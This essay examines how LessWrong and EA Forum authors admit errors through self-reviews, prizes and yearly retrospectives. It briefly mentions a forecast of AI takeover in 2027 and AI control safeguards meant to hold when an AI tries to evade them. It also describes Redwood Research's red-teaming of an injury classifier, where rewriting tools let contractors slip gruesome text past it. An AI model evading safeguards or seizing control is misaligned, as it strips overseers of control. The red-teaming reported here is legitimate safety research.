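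Kokotajlo expressed doubt about his propaganda prediction more than two years before Alexander listed it as a miss. But he didn't call it wrong at the time, and the critique he linked to shows that someone else had questioned it too. In the 2026 interview he said he had "basically missed this", but he was still unsure how large the effect had been, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

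He also tried to explain the mistake, which lay in a political assumption even though the prediction looked like one about technology. In 2021 many technology companies leaned left and seemed willing to use moderation to influence public debate. He had assumed that this would continue, that AI would make it more effective, and that conservatives would respond by building their own internet. Instead, the companies did less of this kind of moderation, and some changed sides.

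Kokotajlo had already called the emphasis on video games a mistake in early 2025, when someone commenting on Spicer's grading asked him what he would change. He told Collier that he should have considered the cost. Processing video in real time takes a lot of computing power, and a chatbot that can play Minecraft wouldn't earn its maker much more money.

Kokotajlo had overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories, which led Collier to suggest that people who expect rapid progress in AI tend to underestimate how long physical projects take. Kokotajlo accepted the mistake but not the general lesson. He pointed out that he had correctly predicted the slow arrival of self-driving cars and had expected only hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026. The factory error is a single case, which isn't enough to establish a general bias. The chatbot forecast doesn't rule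 one out, because software spreads without much construction.

The outside graders also disagreed with each other. Spicer counted the prediction that companies would train nothing substantially bigger in 2024 among the most impressive, but Collier called it a miss, and Kokotajlo agreed with her. The prediction is worded loosely enough to support either verdict. Spicer first checked the prediction about computing power against a model trained with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a fourteenth of Kokotajlo's figure. A reader then suggested Grok-2 as a better comparison, which put the forecast within a factor of two.

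In his self-review, Kokotajlo described a continuation of the forecast in which AI takes over in 2027. This was the part he most wanted on record, but no grader could yet assess it.

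## What authors gain or lose by admitting an error

An author who finds a mistake in a nominated post can describe it in a self-review, fix the post without comment, or do nothing. Under the Review's rules, each choice has different consequences, some of which discourage authors from admitting the mistake.

### One review is enough

A nominated post needs only one review to reach the final vote, but just 149 of the 452 nominated posts from 2021 (33%) received any, according to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* (Raemon, 2023).

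The rules do not exclude reviews by a post's own author. In the comments on the *2020 Review*, one user reported reviewing all of their own unreviewed posts. They also reviewed one post by somebody else because they were sad that nobody had. They skipped any post that had "the necessary one review already", so they clearly had the one-review threshold in mind.

A self-review counts toward the threshold a post must meet to stay in the Review, whether the author writes "This post was wrong" or "I still endorse this". An author who would like people to forget a post therefore has another reason not to review it.

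Critics have the same problem, which is why a user in the 2024 round wanted the threshold to ignore critical reviews. Currently, a critic can avoid helping a bad post only by waiting until someone else has praised it, which takes tedious planning. The user suggested that the site could treat a review as critical if the reviewer had voted against the post, or could let reviewers tick a box to mark it as critical. Authors could also tick the box, which would let them admit a mistake without putting the post on the ballot.

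Someone replied that a review also pushes its post back onto the front page, where people who liked the post will see it and vote for it. They weren't sure this effect needed fixing. The effect matters most for a post that readers have partly forgotten, since a popular post will get votes anyway.

The team hasn't always applied the threshold correctly. A user found *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* on the final ballot for 2024 posts even though it had no reviews. In the 2020 round, *Circling as Cousin to Rationality* was missing from the results even though it got a review on 13 January, apparently in time. The user who noticed suspected a date bug, because the post went up at 2:16 a.m. Central European Time on 1 January 2020, when it was still 2019 in California. These are two posts among hundreds, so an author who wants a place on the ballot would be unwise to rely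 on an exception.

In the first round, authors could also opt out. Raemon reported in *Please Critique Things for the Review!* (2020) that none did. The post describes a nomination as an invitation to "the grown-ups table" and serious scrutiny as a mark of respect. But staying in required very little of authors, since they could leave the scrutiny to others.

### Prize money

The team offered reviewers $2,000 in the first round, the same as it offered the top authors. A commenter on Raemon's appeal estimated the return at roughly $40 for an hour's work, but argued that the real value was much lower because the team would probably pay nothing for most reviews. The same commenter had the impression that the most extensive reviews came from authors reviewing their own posts. That would make sense if money was a weak motive, since authors already know their posts and care what happens to them,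 while a stranger has to read the post first.

Later prize lists mark which winning reviews were self-reviews, so we can compare the prize amounts. The 2021 figures leave out one entry that appears twice.

| Round | Prizes for self-reviews | Prizes for other reviews | Average self-review prize | Average for other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from 2021 | 12 | 37 | $90 | $89 |
| Posts from 2022, first batch | 10 | 9 | $105 | $78 |

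Authors didn't lose out by reviewing their own work. In the 2022 batch, they won three of the four top prizes, worth $200 each. Raemon's stated policy for the 2021 round was to pay $50 for a review with some detail about why a post did or didn't work, $100 for a serious evaluation or significant new information, and more for exceptional effort or value. An author could meet any of these standards without admitting a mistake.

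Some authors won money for reporting failures. 1a3orn won $150, the largest prize for a self-review in the 2021 round, for grading the predictions about EfficientZero, one of which had failed. Logan Strohl received $100 for a self-review of *Catching the Spark*, and Raemon praised Strohl for noticing a place where the original framing was "maybe 50% wrong". Another author won $50 for explaining which attempts to follow their own advice hadn't worked.

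But larger admissions didn't reliably earn larger prizes. In the 2022 batch, janus got $100 for the self-review of *Simulators*, which concedes no error, while eukaryote got $50 for the self-review of a post on fibre arts that had misidentified the oldest known knitting. Raemon seems to have paid for information, which could include an admitted mistake but didn't have to.

Strohl's case is also evidence that authors admit mistakes without expecting money. Strohl was puzzled to win, and Raemon had to explain the prize: "it was a self-review, but I still think those are valuable". Raemon's "but" suggests that self-reviews still had a slightly lower standing than other reviews, even though the prizes were equal. Members of the LessWrong team can't have been after the money either. In the comments on the *2020 Review*, Vaniver withdrew a colleague's prize after learning that staff were ineligible.

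Winning posts earned much more than self-reviews. *Prizes for the 2021 Review* (Raemon, 2023) lists awards of $800, $600 and $400, with $100 for honourable mentions. If admitting an error had dropped a post one tier, its author would have lost between $100 and $300, more than the $90 that an average self-review earned. An author near the top of the ranking would then have done better financially to keep quiet about a serious mistake. Probably few authors made that calculation. Raemon noted that many already had salaries from organisations that gave them time to write, and wasn't sure the prizes were much of a reward.

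Recognition may matter more. When RobertM, a member of the LessWrong team, announced the results for 2024 posts, he listed three reviews he found particularly interesting. One was L Rudolf L's review of his own post on the web novel *Planecrash*. RobertM added that the reviews he found interesting were not generally the ones he agreed with most. That is encouraging for an author with something awkward to report, though a single mention is weak evidence of a general attitude.

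### The cost of being misread

Reviews can also hurt, and the prizes sometimes made the hurt worse. In his 2021 post *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo imagines that researchers have the algorithms of 2020 and a trillion times more computing power. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.) He describes what they could build, then asks how likely it is that some of this would transform the world. He considered the question his main contribution and used the examples to support his own answer, that it was very likely.

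Three reviewers, AdamShimi, Joe Collman and Gyrodiot, objected that the post mattered only if such an increase could plausibly happen soon. Raemon praised their review and considered paying several hundred dollars for it. He also gave $200 to the blogger nostalgebraist, whose review had made him feel he understood the post for the first time.

Kokotajlo was dismayed. He thought the three reviewers had missed the point, since the increase was a hypothetical involving magic, and he wasn't sure nostalgebraist had understood it either. He asked himself how he could have been so unclear.

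Kokotajlo explains why his argument holds even if computing power never increases a trillionfold. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that a trillionfold increase or less would be enough for powerful AI, and he persuades them to raise it to 80%. It would be strange to put all 30 of the added percentage points just below the trillion mark, so some must go to increases of a millionfold or less, which the world might reach fairly soon. The person should then expect powerful AI earlier.

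In a comment under the prize announcement, Kokotajlo admitted that he should have put more of this in the post, and that his examples needed much more support. These are substantial concessions, but a count of self-reviews would not include them. He called the comment a rant and was embarrassed to have written it. Raemon agreed that the three reviewers had characterised the post unfairly, but thought reviewers should sometimes say things that authors dislike. Kokotajlo still supported paying all three reviewers.

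Kokotajlo's reaction shows why an author might put off writing a self-review. Admitting that a post was unclear can look like admitting that its critics were right, and he thought they were wrong about the main point.

### Votes and edits after an admission

Kokotajlo withdrew his argument about technological leads in a review published three days before voting began, with no visible harm to his reputation. The review has 85 points on LessWrong's list of Review announcements. The other two reviews of single posts on that list, both by Turner about other people's work, have 57 and 40. Readers may have upvoted Kokotajlo's review for its improved model of leads rather than for the withdrawal.

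Kokotajlo's post finished 86th of 115 after he had told voters not to include it. Turner's post on power-seeking tied for 18th in the same vote after he had conceded that its original claim was false. He had announced a rewritten version three weeks before voting opened, so voters could reward the corrected argument. The two results may mean that voters care whether a post is useful now, not whether its author once got something wrong. They could also mean that reviews hardly matter and readers preferred Turner's post.

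The second idea has some support. RobertM wrote that at least one review by Zack M. Davis had influenced his vote in the 2024 round, "which not many reviews accomplished". If reviews rarely change the mind of someone who helps run the process, an admission in a review probably loses a post few votes. No one can measure the effect properly without knowing how people would have voted if the author had said nothing.

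Raemon, an organiser of the first round, thought that Yudkowsky's *Local Validity as Key to Sanity and Civilization* made important points but also some unjustified claims. He tentatively thought such posts could go into the book alongside reviews pointing out the doubtful statements. Under this approach, an author could admit to a weak passage without losing a place in the book.

Turner rewrote his post, while Byrnes and Hilton kept theirs and added notes. One reader of the early rounds worried that rewriting would undermine links to the original text. The team explained that the site would show the latest version, with a clear notice that it was a second version.

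Byrnes added his note on the salt-starved rats in 2024, more than two years after the round in which he had reviewed the post. By then, the post could no longer win votes or a prize. The same was true of Turner's work on power-seeking when he warned about it in 2023. These later notes are harsher than the self-reviews they follow. Authors may be more candid once the contest is over, but the two men had also had more time to change their minds.

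### A contest for the worst posts

The most serious objection to the Review as a way of finding errors is that it looks for them in the wrong place. In the 2024 round, a commenter compared its approach to the usual mistake in the Wason selection task, a puzzle from psychology. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number. The right answer is E and 7, because only those two can break the rule, but many people choose E and 4.

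To test the rule that popular LessWrong posts are sound, one would check popular posts for errors and check whether erroneous posts had been popular. The Review instead asks people which posts they still value, and finding that many of these were popular would not test the rule. The commenter therefore proposed an "anti-review", but expected its social dynamics to be even worse than those of the existing contest.

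The defender who preferred to compare karma with the Review's results accepted that an obvious fad might never get a thorough review, but saw no harm in that if everyone already knew it was a fad.

This comparison can't find a false post that readers still believe. It flags posts whose karma far exceeds their Review ranking, such as one in the 95th percentile for karma and the 20th in the Review. It misses a false post in the 95th percentile for both, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* finished fifth in its round, so the comparison wouldn't flag it, although a later experiment counts against the strong claim in its title. The comparison also flags posts without errors. For example, a good summary of one month's news may get high karma and deserve no votes a year later. Most nominated posts never reach the final vote, so they have no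 final ranking to compare.

Another reply was that the site shows well-received criticism beside the winners. For example, a leading post in the round for 2023 posts argued for AI control, which means designing safeguards that hold even if an AI system tries to get around them. People who skim the winners also see an objection by John Wentworth. The person who gave this example advised critics to put their best argument in the first sentence, since many readers will see only that, but conceded that this might not satisfy someone who hoped to change everyone's mind.

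This is a better safeguard than the comparison with karma because it tells readers what might be wrong. It still depends on someone noticing the error and on at least 10 karma of support, often from people who liked the post. Self-reviews can be displayed in the same way, so a popular one that admits a mistake will stay beside the post for as long as the collection exists. This helps an author who wants to stop misleading people, but hurts one who would rather the mistake be forgotten.

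The objection is right about the limits of what the Review can establish, but an anti-review would probably make authors less candid. Authors who admitted an error would make their post more likely to win a prize for being worthless, so they would have good reason to defend it instead. Checking a random sample of high-karma posts would avoid singling anyone out, and would also catch errors that readers still believe, provided the checkers were good enough to recognise them.

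LessWrong has come closer to testing claims directly at least once, in January 2021, when a user posted polls asking how confident people were in 26 claims from posts in the 2019 round. Polls only measure belief, but these let people judge a claim separately from the appeal of the post it came from. The team's more recent experiment, prediction markets on which posts will do well in the Review, gives people a reason to guess what voters will like but not to find out whether a post is true.

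### The 2023 call for an alignment review

Habryka's *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review* (10 January 2023) asked alignment researchers to take part in the Review as a trial for a better review process. Many people had told him the field needed more review. He had hesitated to create an official process because researchers disagreed about basic standards and he lacked the time to maintain it. Users had nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021, and Habryka thought the top ten deserved detailed reviews because people might base new research on them.

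He had named Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris among the people he had talked to about this. Shah replied that he found much alignment writing confused or poorly argued, but doubted that reviews would help, because reviewers would have to reason better than the authors to fix these problems. He also expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about which research was worth doing and to neglect the details. Shlegeris felt the same about reviews on the Alignment Forum.

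One commenter pointed out that reviewers can help even if they make as many mistakes as authors, as long as the mistakes are different. If an author and a reviewer each have an independent 30% chance of overlooking an error, both will miss it only 9% of the time. Shah accepted the logic and admitted he had overstated his case, but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much. His doubt is reasonable if reviewers share the authors' assumptions, because they will then tend to miss the same errors.

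Shah already gave authors feedback, mostly on papers and mostly in private. He estimated that publishing it would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and hold himself to a higher standard. Private comments may well lead authors to fix mistakes, but the public sees no admission of error.

Another participant proposed a journal that would pay for careful reviews, reject unsuitable papers within a week and return first reviews within two. Existing venues took about four months and had few experts in alignment. Someone else preferred to turn the Alignment Forum into the journal, with structured reviews and a ranking based on them, to avoid dividing people's attention. A third had heard several such proposals and said none had come to anything, mainly because the people involved were busy.

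The discussion was mostly about outside reviewers, with little about what would make authors reassess their own work. It had little immediate effect. On 23 January, nearly two weeks after Habryka's appeal, Raemon wrote that nobody had yet written a particularly in-depth review during that year's review phase, and offered between $300 and $1,000 for very comprehensive ones. LessWrong's list of Review announcements, which runs to February 2026, includes no separate alignment review, and alignment posts still go through the same three phases as all other posts.

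## Whether the reassessment would have happened anyway

An author may discover an error in an old post only when rereading it for the Review, or may have known about it for months and use the Review to report it. Ending the Review would mean fewer reassessments in the first case, but in the second, authors might report the errors elsewhere, later or not at all.

Timing can help show whether the Review prompted a reassessment. If an author admitted an error in a comment or an edit before the round opened, the Review did not cause the discovery. The lack of an earlier admission is weaker evidence that it did, because people can change their minds privately.

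### When the errors came to light

The table covers five self-reviews whose history is fairly well known.

| Post | Before the round opened | New in the self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo on soft takeoff (2019) | He found the flaw while writing an improved version | A public account of the flaw |
| Turner on power-seeking (2019) | Kosoy and Shah found a misinterpreted result, and he amended the post | A counterexample to the general claim |
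| Byrnes on salt-starved rats (2020) | He changed one explanation after comments and added a note doubting the amygdala's role | A new location in the brain, and the reversal of the earlier change |
| 1a3orn on EfficientZero (2021) | No known admission about the forecasts | One of three forecasts had failed |
| Kokotajlo's forecast for 2022 to 2026 (2021) | No known admission; Meta announced its Diplomacy system less than two weeks earlier | AI had mastered Diplomacy early |

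Kokotajlo found the flaw in his takeoff argument independently of the Review. But he doesn't seem to have described it publicly until January 2021, about 17 months after the post appeared. By then voters were about to judge the post, which gave him a deadline and a reason to explain the flaw. The Review probably affected when readers learned of it, and perhaps whether they learned of it at all.

Turner was already extending his theorems for a paper, so he might well have found the counterexample without the Review. His complete rewrite of the post is easier to credit to the Review, since he did it for the Review. Byrnes kept reading neuroscience and would probably have revised where he placed the salt detector again anyway, but he would have had little reason to list six corrections in one place without a Review under way.

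The forecasts are different. 1a3orn only had to look up whether anyone had beaten EfficientZero's score, which an author can easily forget to do. Kokotajlo's better-known forecast attracted outside graders years after its round had ended, but few forecasts on LessWrong get that much attention. The reassessments that the Review most likely caused are therefore modest, with an author checking an old prediction that nobody else was following.

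These five authors wrote unusually detailed self-reviews, perhaps because they had kept thinking about the subject. The table may therefore exaggerate how often authors know about a problem in advance.

### What the notification prompts

The short-story author who heard that their story was a finalist says the site's message prompted their self-review. That shows the message can prompt an author to write, but not that it helps anyone find a mistake. Another author in LessWrong's listing for posts from 2023, answering the standard question about changing their mind, said they had since done so about many things, but not about the points in the post, which they thought had solid foundations. The fault they named was how they had handled replies to comments.

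Readers mention rereading more often than authors do. One reviewer had forgotten a post they had strongly upvoted, and learned a lot from rereading it. janus endorsed everything they *remembered* writing in *Simulators*, which suggests that they had not reread it. An author who reviews a post from memory can report a change of mind but is unlikely to notice a false sentence.

Some self-reviews show authors returning to work they had neglected. One author, who had investigated attention spans, was unhappy at not having updated the investigation over the past year and pointed to new research finding that adults' attention spans have plausibly increased. Another had ended a post with three questions, hoping to write about some of them soon, but never did, and used the self-review to answer them briefly.

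Matthew Barnett also wrote his self-review a year later, for his post on value misspecification. He had not changed his mind about the content, but he agreed with another user, Seth Herd, who had already called the post important but badly executed. Barnett blamed his own careless language for some of the misreadings.

The Review may be a useful place to report discoveries even if it prompts few of them. A reviewer in the same round complained that LessWrong lacks a good system for handling alleged flaws in older posts, even though the most highly rated posts have become more visible. Authors can add a note to a post at any time, but people who read the post a year ago are unlikely to see the note.

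### Redwood's early correction

Redwood Research published a much more serious correction without waiting for a review round. In May 2022, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) described a project to build a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to block any story continuation in which someone was injured. They used adversarial training, in which people search for examples that fool a system and researchers then train the system on those examples. The task stood in for future situations where a single failure by an AI system could be catastrophic.

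An accompanying blog post reported that the method had made the classifier more robust to attacks by people working unaided, by automatic paraphrasing, and by people using a special rewriting tool. Four months later, on 17 September, Daniel Ziegler published *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022) under his username. The team had hoped for a classifier that, as far as they could tell, never missed an injury, but theirs still failed on randomly sampled text, and adversarial training had not reduced that failure rate.

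The classifier also missed blatant cases. One of Ziegler's colleagues took about 40 minutes with the rewriting tools to produce a passage containing a gruesome death. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious. The team said the blog post's tone had been too positive, regretted the misleading impression, and put a notice at the top.

Ziegler gave several explanations. Contractors were told to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. The team updated the model only once while collecting examples with the final tools, which let contractors repeat the same tricks. The classifier could also fail because its reading comprehension was too weak, and a larger model might have fixed that without teaching researchers much about alignment. Because of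 these mistakes, the team did not think the project showed that adversarial training fails, either.

A reader questioned another of the project's claims, that finding an example that fooled the original classifier was about 1,000 times cheaper with its tools than by chance. Contractors with the tools could find one every 13 minutes, at a cost of about $8. The reader pointed out that the comparison was unfair, since people without the tools would also do much better than chance, and the team agreed. In later experiments, the tools made contractors about twice as fast at finding weak examples, though the team thought the advantage was larger for blatant ones.

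Posts from 2022 did not enter the Review until December 2023, more than 14 months after this correction. None of the 54 self-reviews in the count opens with as large a concession. Redwood had some advantages over a typical author, including colleagues to run new experiments and a measurable goal that the classifier had clearly missed. But the team could have left the optimistic post alone, and Habryka later praised the team for admitting the overstatement.

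### Yearly retrospectives

Other researchers review their work on their own fixed schedule. Byrnes published *My AGI safety research—2025 review, '26 plans* on 11 December 2025. Since at least 2022, he had held two general ideas for aligning brain-like AI. In one, developers would give the AI desires that people approve of and hope those desires survive as it learns and finds new options. Byrnes now thought both had "severe issues" that might be unsolvable, and he had no better ideas.

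Byrnes also listed an important correction to a 2024 post, and doubted whether he stood by everything in a 2025 post on how an AI's desires might change as it learns. LessWrong's round for 2024 posts had opened ten days earlier, but he describes the correction as part of his work during 2025, so the round is unlikely to have prompted it. The 2025 post would not be eligible for review for another year.

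Byrnes is franker here about his research as a whole than in his self-reviews, but he gives less detail about particular errors. He covers the correction in part of a sentence and a link, whereas his self-review of the post on rats explained six points. He also thanks a coworker for catching a critical mistake in an early draft of another post, which led him to rethink and rewrite it completely. The Review can't record such errors because they are never published.

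John Wentworth also writes about his plan for AI alignment around the end of each year. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he and David Lorell report that it has changed little. Most of their work concerns "natural abstraction", the idea that the physical world makes some summaries of it useful to any observer. In a box of gas, for example, collisions between molecules quickly amplify any uncertainty about their motion. Soon the only useful information left to any observer, human or superintelligent, is the gas's energy, volume and number of molecules.

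Wentworth and Lorell regard "natural latents", their mathematical account of such summaries, as a major step. They acknowledge that it leaves problems unsolved, including how minds should represent the information and how to find the laws that connect the variables. They don't identify any of their earlier claims as wrong.

Wentworth and Lorell's commenters were harsher. The two had written that singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning, gives the right mental picture of how neural networks learn. One commenter thought this was probably wrong, because the basic theory describes a learner that considers every possible setting of the network, while ordinary training searches only near its current position, which limits what it can find. Another thought that natural latents had brought little progress and that Wentworth and Lorell had generalised from too few examples.

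Wentworth had been more self-critical a year earlier. He had expected alignment to soon become a field with shared foundations, which would have sped up progress. In the 2024 update he said he had largely given up on that expectation and put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. The expectation was about the field, so he could give it up without changing the mathematics.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz looked back at his own posts in late 2022, about a year before they could enter the Review. He commented mainly on the reception and usefulness of his ten most-read posts, and had some regrets about structure and emphasis. The only clear change of substance was about long Covid. He stood by his conclusions but had become somewhat less worried, because better-controlled studies suggested he had underestimated how many of the symptoms were coincidental or had existed before the infection.

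Outside the top ten, Mowshowitz discussed his criticism of how Meta's AI played Diplomacy. The man who built it had objected in the comments, and Mowshowitz had already added the other side of the story to the post. In the retrospective, he conceded that he had held the AI to too high a standard. He was less thorough about a post on the Canadian government's freezing of protesters' bank accounts, asking whether the concerns had been overblown but leaving the question open. A reader then looked it up and reported that the government had given up this power two days after the post.

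Like most self-reviews, these yearly retrospectives are more about priorities and presentation than about false claims. Redwood's correction is the exception. All four examples come from people who research or write full-time and whose colleagues, funders or large audience expect news of their work. Occasional contributors to LessWrong have no such routine, so the Review may make more difference to them than to professional researchers.

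Authors who write their own retrospectives choose which work to discuss, but in the Review voters choose the posts, and they may pick one that its author has stopped thinking about. Mowshowitz took his traffic figures to suggest that few people read anything months or years after it is published, so without the Review an old post may get little scrutiny.

### The Effective Altruism Forum's only review

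The Effective Altruism Forum copied the process once, which makes it a useful comparison. *Effective Altruism: The First Decade* (2021) announced a review of everything published before 2021 and described it as a chance for authors to "fix errors or make changes". The organisers set aside up to $5,000 for authors who updated their posts, $5,000 for the top posts and up to $5,000 for the best reviews. One user asked them to let authors review their own work. Authors already could, but they could not vote for it.

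Reviewers were scarce. Of the 592 posts users nominated, only 61 had a review shortly before the original deadline. The organisers extended the deadline by four days, and 145 posts, or 24% of those nominated, reached the final vote. On LessWrong, *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* gives a comparable figure of 32%, even though it counts only reviewed posts with a positive vote total.

Nobody seems to have published a total for the Forum's self-reviews. *Results from the First Decade Review* (Lizka, 2022) identifies seven authors who reviewed their own posts. Adam Gleave clearly did too, since he discusses how much impact he had hoped his report would have. Michael Aird, one of these eight, won a prize for three self-reviews, so there were at least ten self-reviews in total. Six of the 13 people who won prizes for reviews had written about their own work.

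Of ten recent reviews on an EA Forum page, two were self-reviews, and in five more the reviewer disclosed a connection to the work, such as having supervised the research. This suggests that people close to the work also wrote many of the reviews that weren't self-reviews. The proportion may not hold for the whole event, because these were only the newest reviews when the page was viewed, and one person wrote several of them.

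Some of the self-reviews were candid. Rohin Shah had warned of traps facing organisations that promote effective altruism instead of doing direct work. He now thought the biggest criticism of his post was that it hadn't shown that any of the traps occurred in practice. David Moss explained which results from a survey had held up, which had not, and where the presentation of the data was misleading. Peter Wildeford had advised the movement in 2014 to limit how strange it appeared. By 2022 he thought it had become credible enough to be weird, though he didn't think the old advice had been mistaken.

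Ordinary criticism also led to a correction on the Forum before its review began. Luisa Rodriguez had modelled how many people would die in a famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. The model was concrete enough for readers to find its main errors, and she revised it. In the Forum's review, Kit Harris, who had spent about two days checking this and related posts, praised that openness to correction.

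There is less evidence that the money for updates had any effect. Lizka announced $10,000 for top posts and $2,500 for reviews, but nothing for revising a post. A later EA Forum summary mentions prizes for revisions, but Lizka's list of winners includes none. The $10,000 equals the original budgets for top posts and updates combined, which may mean that few authors had revised anything.

The organisers don't appear to have explained why they never repeated the event, although one user had suggested making it annual. Lizka mentions that there were few reviews and that the team was very short of time. The results came out in May, more than three months after voting closed, and the employee who usually wrote the Forum's updates had left during the process. These are plausible reasons for stopping, but nobody on the team has confirmed them.

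In place of the review, the Forum let users mark posts from the past year as "most valuable" on a page summarising their activity. Lizka (2023) reports in *Posts from 2022 you thought were valuable (or underrated)* that few people did, and that the leading posts received 18 votes each. Lizka (2024), in *Posts from 2023 you thought were valuable (and underrated)*, repeated the exercise almost unchanged. It takes far less work than a review, but it doesn't prompt authors to say whether they still believe what they wrote. Nobody has measured whether authors now correct their posts less often, so we can't tell from the Forum how much a review adds.

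### A survey of researchers

Surveys can reach people who change their minds without saying so. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer et al., 2021) reports on the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which collected statements from psychologists who no longer trusted one of their own published findings. In an accompanying survey of roughly 300 researchers, about 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, but fewer than a fifth of those had said so publicly. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 13% of LessWrong self-reviews that admit a substantive error. The survey covered all of a researcher's findings, so those with more papers had more chances to answer yes, while the LessWrong count considers one post at a time. Researchers can also lose confidence because of new evidence, without having made a mistake. And everyone in the LessWrong count had already chosen to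 comment in public, while most of the researchers who had lost confidence had not. If LessWrong's authors are similar to these researchers, many of those who never wrote a self-review may have private doubts about their posts.
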